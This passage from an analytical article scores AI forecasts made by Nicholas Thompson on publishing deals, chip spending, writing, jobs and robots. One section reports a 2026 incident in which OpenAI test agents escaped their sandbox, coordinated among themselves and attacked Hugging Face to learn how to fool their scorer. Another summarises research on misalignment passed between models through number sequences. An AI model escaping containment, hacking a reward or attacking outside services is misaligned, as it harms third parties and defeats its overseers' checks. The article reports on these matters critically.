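The licensing argument has a better chance in the Times case than it had in California, because the case is in New York, where the Texaco decision binds the trial judge and the California rulings do not. But the Times has little need of The Atlantic's deal to make that argument. News Corp's deal with OpenAI, signed a week earlier, was reported at $250 million over five years. The Times has sold licences itself, including one to Amazon in 2025. According to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), Rob Kelly, who keeps a list of AI licensing deals, traces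 the market back to a $100 million arrangement between the Times and Google. OpenAI can reply that deals like The Atlantic's cover much more than training, or that it paid to avoid lawsuits.

The case was still unresolved in late November 2026, when Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026) listed the Times among the publishers suing AI companies. Davies and Guaglione (2026) reported in *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* that newly unsealed material in the case could strengthen publishers' position in court and in licensing talks. Kelly expects OpenAI to settle before it goes public. The Brazilian newspaper Folha has already ended its suit against OpenAI with a commercial deal, as Tobitt (2026) reported in *Who's suing AI and who's signing*.

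Thompson's claim is too vague to score, though the legal reasoning behind it was sound. A settlement would leave the claim untested, and even a victory wouldn't prove it unless the judge relied on deals like his. Thompson himself told Patel that the case would depend on "1000 things that are more important".

### What training data is worth

Thompson has become steadily less confident that AI companies will keep paying for text to train on. In July 2024 he told Patel that the OpenAI money was "of course" material for 2024 and 2025, but that nobody should count on it in 2026. Some developers had told him they would soon not need publishers because they could train on synthetic data, which is text generated by AI models. That December, when Safian asked whether the partnership would meaningfully benefit the business, he said no and added that some advertisers paid more. The two answers are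 hard to reconcile, though he may have meant that the payment was noticeable in the accounts but didn't change the company's prospects. The price is secret, so outsiders can't tell which answer was closer to the truth.

About a year later, he said that prices had peaked and that he wished he had signed more deals. He also doubted that AI companies would renew their existing deals, because of synthetic data.

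Thompson seems to have been right about prices, judging by the few that have leaked. In November 2026, Everything-PR still listed News Corp's 2024 contract as the largest on record. Press reports put the Times's deal with Amazon at $20 million to $25 million a year, about half of what News Corp gets from OpenAI. But AI companies kept signing deals. Digiday's *A timeline of the major deals between publishers and AI tech companies* shows that Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all signed publishers in the second half of 2025, so Thompson would probably have found other buyers. The evidence is thin and supports a rating of "partly borne out" at most.

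Nearly all the 2024 deals on Kelly's list included training. By September 2026 training was the main emphasis in only 40% to 50% of deals, and more of the money was going towards the use of articles when a model answers a question. This fits Thompson's sense that training rights were losing value, but synthetic data may not be the reason. Kelly thinks it is a mistake to say that models have run out of material to train on. Synthetic data is also most useful in subjects like mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. No model can generate a true account of this morning's events, so somebody still has to report them.

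The first known test of his doubt about renewals went against him. On 3 December 2026 Future (2026), the British publisher of PC Gamer and many other specialist titles, announced that OpenAI had renewed its partnership with the company. The announcement emphasized that Future's articles would continue to appear in ChatGPT. In *GamesRadar+, PC Gamer, and Edge owner Future renews OpenAI partnership*, Kerr (2026) added that Future would give ChatGPT to its whole workforce while cutting jobs. One renewal doesn't settle whether his doubt was justified, particularly if OpenAI was paying to display articles and not to train on them.

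OpenAI's two years of training rights to The Atlantic's work should have ended around May 2026, and it is not publicly known whether OpenAI renewed them. Thompson discussed the deal on Channels with Peter Kafka that September. The episode notes list what the deal "has and hasn't delivered" as a topic but don't mention a renewal. They also include his view that bots and AI agents are taking over more of the web, and that publishers may have to find a way to earn money from them.

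### His remedies

By January 2026 Thompson had concluded that AI companies should share revenue with publishers continuously rather than pay one-off licensing fees. His favourite example was ProRata, a startup whose board he sits on. Its software estimates how much each source contributed to an answer, then divides half the revenue among the sources in those proportions. If The Atlantic supplied 6% of an answer, it would get 3% of the revenue.

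The sums are small unless many people use the product. If each answer earned two cents from advertising, a million answers like the one above would bring in $20,000, and ProRata would set aside $10,000 of that for publishers. The Atlantic would get $600 and The Guardian $400. These payments also depend on percentages that are only estimates, because a language model blends its sources and there is no agreed way to measure how much of a paragraph came from each one.

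Thompson also suggested that a chatbot could show a subscription link to people who seemed likely to subscribe, or let existing subscribers connect their accounts and get answers that draw on The Atlantic. He told Berman that no big AI company had done any of these things, but he hoped one would within a year.

None has adopted ProRata's method since, though a few companies have tried related ideas. In 2025 Perplexity set aside $42.5 million to share with publishers, and Microsoft agreed to pay the magazine company People Inc. according to how much Microsoft used its articles. Yelp's deal with OpenAI, which puts a button for requesting a quote in ChatGPT's answers, resembles the subscription link, and Kelly expects the Times to ask for something similar. As far as Kelly knew in September 2026, ProRata had not yet paid its publishers anything.

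The other remedy was to block AI crawlers, the programs that copy websites for AI companies. Publishers had long used a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away. Thompson compared it to a no-trespassing sign and said that AI companies cared "zero" about it. The Atlantic uses Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites and can refuse connections from crawlers. In July 2025, Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and testing a way to charge AI companies for access.

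Blocking doesn't need the AI companies' consent, which is its great advantage over revenue sharing. Thompson claimed only that it gave publishers "a little bit of leverage", which seems about right. It can't recover what companies have already copied, and it works badly against Google, which uses the same crawler for ordinary search and for AI Overviews. A publisher that blocks that crawler also disappears from the search results, and few publishers can do without search traffic yet.

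| Claim | Verdict, December 2026 | How surprising when made |
|---|---|---|
| AI search will be "one of the fundamental ways" people navigate the web (May 2024) | Borne out | Low: Google had just launched AI answers |
| AI search will start to work (July 2024) | Borne out | Moderate |
| In three years AI search will not send The Atlantic as many readers as Google did (July 2024) | Not yet due (July 2027); very likely a hit | Low |
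| The Atlantic's deal makes a Times victory more likely (July 2024) | Too vague to score | – |
| In three years people will use answer engines and not click out (December 2024) | Not yet due (December 2027); clicks already falling | Moderate |
| OpenAI's payments will not meaningfully benefit the business (December 2024) | Too vague to score: no threshold, and the price is secret | – |
| No media company is fully resilient if AI keeps improving (December 2024) | Too vague to score | – |
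| Prices for training data have peaked (about a year later) | Partly borne out: no larger deal reported, but few prices are public | Moderate |
| AI companies may not renew deals, because of synthetic data (about a year later) | Too vague to score: one known renewal, on undisclosed terms | – |

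## His forecasts on AI companies, abilities, jobs and accidents

In December 2024, Thompson told Masters of Scale that companies were buying Nvidia's chips as though AI would bring in $600 billion, when it was bringing in about $100 billion, a gap of $500 billion. He said companies would eventually buy fewer chips if they couldn't make money from them, but he leaned towards thinking they would find a way to profit.

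His figures match those in "AI's $600B Question", which David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia published in June 2024. Cahn doubled Nvidia's expected data-centre sales of about $150 billion a year to cover buildings, power and other equipment. He doubled the result again because companies that sell computing expect to keep about half of their revenue after direct costs. The $600 billion is therefore the revenue needed to justify a year's spending at that rate.

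The companies did keep buying. Nvidia's revenue rose 65% to $216 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2026. AI revenue also grew quickly, with OpenAI's annualised revenue above $20 billion by the end of 2025 and Anthropic saying in April 2026 that its own had passed $30 billion. But spending grew so much that the gap widened. By early 2026 Nvidia's data-centre sales were running at about $250 billion a year, which by Cahn's arithmetic requires roughly $1 trillion of revenue. AI revenue would have needed to reach $500 billion to keep the gap where it was. Thompson set no date for the spending to pay off, so "partly borne out" seems fair.

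Nvidia was worth more than $3 trillion when he spoke, and in October 2025 it became the first company to reach $5 trillion. A year later chip stocks lost about a quarter of their value in two months, according to 24/7 Wall St. (December 2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Bubble + The Productivity Paradox + India’s AI Summit* raised a narrower worry, that there was an OpenAI bubble rather than a general AI one. Trouble for OpenAI would still hurt Nvidia, because OpenAI's plans account for so much of the demand for chips.

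Thompson also guessed, wrongly, that Meta would find "a really smart way" to make Llama, its open-weight model, a core part of the company. Llama 4 disappointed developers in April 2025, Chinese companies took over much of the open-weight field, and a year later Meta released its new model, Muse Spark, without publishing the weights. His forecast that Apple would "figure out" AI that runs on the phone itself, perhaps in two years, is too vague to score. Apple agreed in January 2026 to build its next models on Google's Gemini, which could count for or against the forecast.

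### OpenAI's lead and its structure

Thompson said that OpenAI's lead over the field narrowed every six months, and it continued to narrow. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 reported that the score difference between the first and tenth models on a public leaderboard, where users vote between two anonymous answers, had shrunk from 11.9% to 5.4% in a year. In December 2025 Sam Altman declared a "code red" inside OpenAI after Google released Gemini 3, and in November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first.

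In the same interview he called Anthropic the most interesting company to watch, because he wanted to know whether its founding principles would survive. It was a good choice, though not a forecast. According to the notes for The New Yorker Radio Hour's *Kevin Roose on a Year of A.I. Boom and Backlash*, Anthropic has since sold shares to the public and is now one of the largest companies in the world.

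Thompson was half right about OpenAI's structure. A non-profit controlled OpenAI, and he expected it to become "like every other company" over time. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. It also dropped the cap on investors' returns. But the non-profit kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint the board, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware pressed OpenAI to keep the non-profit in control. The forecast wasn't very bold, since the press had reported OpenAI's plans to restructure three months before he made it.

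### Writing and reporting

A month later, in TechStuff's *How to be a (Rational!) Techno-Enthusiast* (2025), Thompson said he had asked Leopold Aschenbrenner how long serious publications would keep a "moat" against AI, meaning a lasting competitive advantage. Aschenbrenner said three years. "I think the moat is much longer," Thompson said. He did not date their conversation, but the three years can't end before 2027, so it is too early to score the disagreement.

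The first of his two reasons was that there was "no indication whatsoever" that AI could write with style and voice, beyond "poems that are kind of silly". That claim was already too strong. Two months earlier, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery had published an experiment in Scientific Reports in which 1,634 people tried to tell poems by ChatGPT from poems by famous poets. The participants were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In a second experiment, readers rated the AI poems higher on average. Those readers weren't poetry experts, and Thompson could reasonably answer that easy verse pleases people who rarely read poems.

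That answer doesn't work against a later study by Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon, "Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers" (2025). They had writers trained in graduate writing programmes imitate 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words, and had AI models do the same. Then 159 readers, some also trained writers, compared the passages in pairs without knowing who had written which.

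When the researchers gave the models only instructions and examples, the expert readers strongly preferred the human writing. The odds ratio for quality was 0.13, where 1 means no preference and lower values favour the humans. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI, with an odds ratio of 8.16 for closeness to the author's style and 1.87 for quality. The training and writing cost a median of $81 per author.

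So Thompson was describing a real weakness of ordinary chatbots, but further training could remove it, and his claim is not borne out. The study tested imitations of 450 words, which are very different from a 10,000-word article with an argument and a structure, but its models dated from 2024 and were much weaker than today's. The result is also awkward for a publisher, because the improvement came from training on a large body of one writer's work, and The Atlantic has licensed its archive to OpenAI. Thompson still held his view in the autumn of 2025, when he told Molloy that AI was "a crappy writer".

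His second reason was that AI "cannot report". Robert Worth had been with Ukrainian fighters for The Atlantic, and Thompson said there was "no way in hell" a bot would get such men to talk honestly on the phone. This reason has held up better. AI can conduct interviews, and in December 2025 Anthropic published the results of 1,250 interviews in which its model Claude asked working people about their use of AI. But those people had volunteered and had little to hide. Getting a frightened or hostile source to talk takes trust and often physical presence, and no AI system does that work for a magazine.

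### The accident he predicted for 2026

In his January 2026 interview with Berman, Thompson predicted that an AI system would fail that year in a way nobody could explain. He gave a plane crash and a brief market fall as examples. He thought people would panic and then turn to interpretability. This is his most interesting forecast because it has a deadline and predicts a series of events, each of which needs its own score.

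The closest match came in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board they had improvised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack, getting into several other services on the way (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The AI Incident Database lists a report that a customer of a second technology firm was among the victims.

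The forecast was therefore right that an AI failure would have outside victims. The failure was much less serious than a plane crash, and most people's lives went on as before.

At first, Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI didn't discover that the agents were its own until 20 July, about a week after the attack peaked. A few days later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) that the company was still "really trying to understand everything that happened".

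By late August the investigators could explain most of it. Some of the test problems were so hard that their own writers suspected they were impossible. The agents looked for ways to get credit without solving them, and 93% of the tasks they discussed on the board came from the hardest 22%. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could fool it. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model learns to get the reward in a way its trainers never intended, and the problem was well known long before July. Justin Cappos, a professor quoted in NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, gave much the same explanation when he said that models in general pursue a goal by any available means unless someone trains them not to. A listener in January would have expected the failure to stay unexplained, so this part was a miss.

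"Panic" is partly right, because there was alarm in the industry and in government but no sign of the public panic that would follow a plane crash. Newport, in *Did OpenAI’s New Model Go Rogue?*, collected some of the early coverage, including The Wall Street Journal's phrase "the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares" and The Hill's report that Washington was "on high alert". OpenAI paused training for two weeks, according to Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. Others were calmer, including Alan Woodward, a visiting professor, who told Scientific American that the agent had not really run amok.

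The turn to interpretability that Thompson forecast hasn't happened. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* described a debate about stronger guardrails, and OpenAI's remedies were better isolation of its tests and closer monitoring of what agents do and write, including the reasoning they write out as they work. Reading that reasoning gave METR and Redwood most of their answers, but it doesn't explain how a model produces the text. The investigators had little need for interpretability because they had about 1,300 transcripts in plain language, while Thompson's forecast depended on a failure that left no such record.

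### Number sequences and interpretability

One experiment behind his worry did involve a signal that people can't read. In "Subliminal Learning" (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They threw out any answer that contained something other than numbers in the right format, then trained a second model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the second model chose the owl about 12% of the time before the training and more than 60% afterwards.

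A more worrying version used a teacher that had learned bad behaviour from insecure code. The researchers removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666, but a student trained on the remaining lists still gave harmful answers to ordinary questions nearly 10% of the time. Students trained on numbers from normal teachers did so less than 1% of the time.

The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. To see why, suppose both start with the same parameters, and the teacher's parameters then change by a small amount d. Its outputs change by about Jd, where J records how strongly each output responds to each parameter. In the simplest case, training the student to copy those outputs moves its parameters in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between that movement and d is |Jd|², which can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher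 and usually moves towards it, whatever the training data is about. The argument fails if the two models start from different parameters. It also covers only one small step of training, so it makes the experimental result less surprising but doesn't guarantee it.

This condition limits the danger, because a preference can't spread between just any two AIs. Some danger remains, since developers often train a new model on text from an older model in the same family. Filtering that text for bad content would not be enough, which is a good argument for looking inside models.

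Thompson said that interpretability was falling behind. In March 2026 he told students at Washington University in St. Louis that the people building AI "don't really know how to control it", according to Student Life's *CEO of The Atlantic encourages “engaged optimism” about AI in WashU talk* (2026). The July incident supports that remark, though AI companies had often admitted this themselves.

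Thompson's claim that interpretability is losing ground is too vague to score, because nobody has a common scale for how well people understand models and how capable the models are. He is probably right if he meant that understanding grows more slowly than ability. In April 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that models might become extremely powerful before anyone understood them. Late that year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would stop trying to fully reverse-engineer models and would work on partial methods with practical uses. But the field has more money and people than ever. The interpretability company Goodfire raised $150 million in February 2026, and Anthropic has a "psych team" that studies how models think. The team's leader appeared on the Niskanen Center's *AI psychology with Jack Lindsey*.

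### Productivity, jobs and robots

In the same January interview he expected real productivity gains from AI in 2026. The best evidence for them comes from programming. In 2025, METR found that 16 experienced developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. In a follow-up published in February 2026, developers from the first study took about 18% less time with AI. The margin of error included no effect, but the estimate probably understated the speedup, because many developers left out tasks they refused to do without AI.

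Gains across the economy are less clear. Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in four countries for "Firm Data on AI" (February 2026). More than 80% of firms reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. One reason for the delay may be that much of what a company knows is in its private data and its employees' heads. Anthropic's Jack Clark and Peter McCrory discussed this subject in an August interview, which The Transcript Desk recorded in *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*. The evidence supports a rating of "partly borne out" at most.

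Thompson expected AI to cause limited job losses outside a few professions. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported that white-collar employment in the United States had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. They counted 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend predicted. Axios, in "1m+ missing jobs", attributed the gap to a lack of hiring rather than layoffs and said AI was a possible cause. Thompson was right that there would be no wave of layoffs, but the shortfall affects a wider range of office work than "a few professions" suggests.

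Thompson's claim that entry-level work was shrinking is better supported. Using payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in "Canaries in the Coal Mine?" (2025) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to other work since late 2022, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady. Higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring by technology companies may explain some of the decline. Thompson expected entry-level work to recover within two to three years, a forecast that runs until January 2029. This prediction is riskier because companies would have to start hiring juniors again while AI kept getting better at junior work.

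By March he was telling students that AI had not been proved to cause mass unemployment among young workers, though hiring was down in engineering and media. He recommended the fields with the most churn, "because that's where the action is". This recommendation is advice more than a forecast, and no observation could show it to be right or wrong.

The last of his January claims was that robots would need something other than today's language models. The usual argument is that a robot has to predict the effects of its movements and react in a fraction of a second, and a model learns little about either from text. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis tested this in "Can language models drive a humanoid robot?", which gave general-purpose models control of a simulated humanoid and ten tasks to do. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. That is much better than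 Thompson's claim suggests, though the model is newer than those he was talking about, and a simulated robot is easier to control than a real one. Companies that build robots have mostly started from a language model and added training on robot movements, as Google DeepMind did with Gemini Robotics.

| Claim | Verdict, December 2026 | How surprising when made |
|---|---|---|
| AI spending will pay off and companies will keep buying Nvidia chips (December 2024) | Partly borne out: purchases grew, but so did the revenue gap | Moderate |
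| Meta will make Llama a core part of the company (December 2024) | Not borne out | Moderate |
| Apple will figure out on-device AI (December 2024) | Too vague to score | – |
| OpenAI's lead narrows every six months (December 2024) | Borne out | Low: rivals were already close |
| OpenAI will become like every other company (December 2024) | Partly borne out: for-profit, but a non-profit appoints the board | Low: OpenAI was planning to restructure |
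| Serious publications have a moat for much longer than three years (January 2025) | Not yet due (2027 at the earliest) | Moderate |
| There is no sign that AI can write with style and voice (January 2025) | Not borne out | Low: a common view among writers |
| AI cannot do The Atlantic's kind of reporting (January 2025) | Borne out | Low |
| A serious AI failure will happen in 2026 (January 2026) | Borne out | Moderate |
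| Nobody will be able to explain it | Not borne out: investigators explained most of it within weeks | High |
| It will cause panic | Partly borne out: alarm in industry and government | Moderate |
| It will turn attention to interpretability | Not borne out: the response was monitoring and isolation | High |
| Interpretability is losing ground (January 2026) | Too vague to score | – |
| AI will bring real productivity gains in 2026 (January 2026) | Partly borne out: in programming, less clearly elsewhere | Low |
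| Job losses will be limited outside a few professions (January 2026) | Partly borne out: few layoffs, but a wide shortfall in hiring | Moderate |
| Entry-level work is shrinking (January 2026) | Borne out | Low: payroll data already showed it |
| Entry-level work will recover in two to three years (January 2026) | Not yet due (January 2029) | High |
| Robots need something other than today's language models (January 2026) | Partly borne out | Moderate |
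| AI developers don't really know how to control their models (March 2026) | Borne out | Low: developers had said so |
| Fields with the most churn are the best for graduates (March 2026) | Too vague to score | – |
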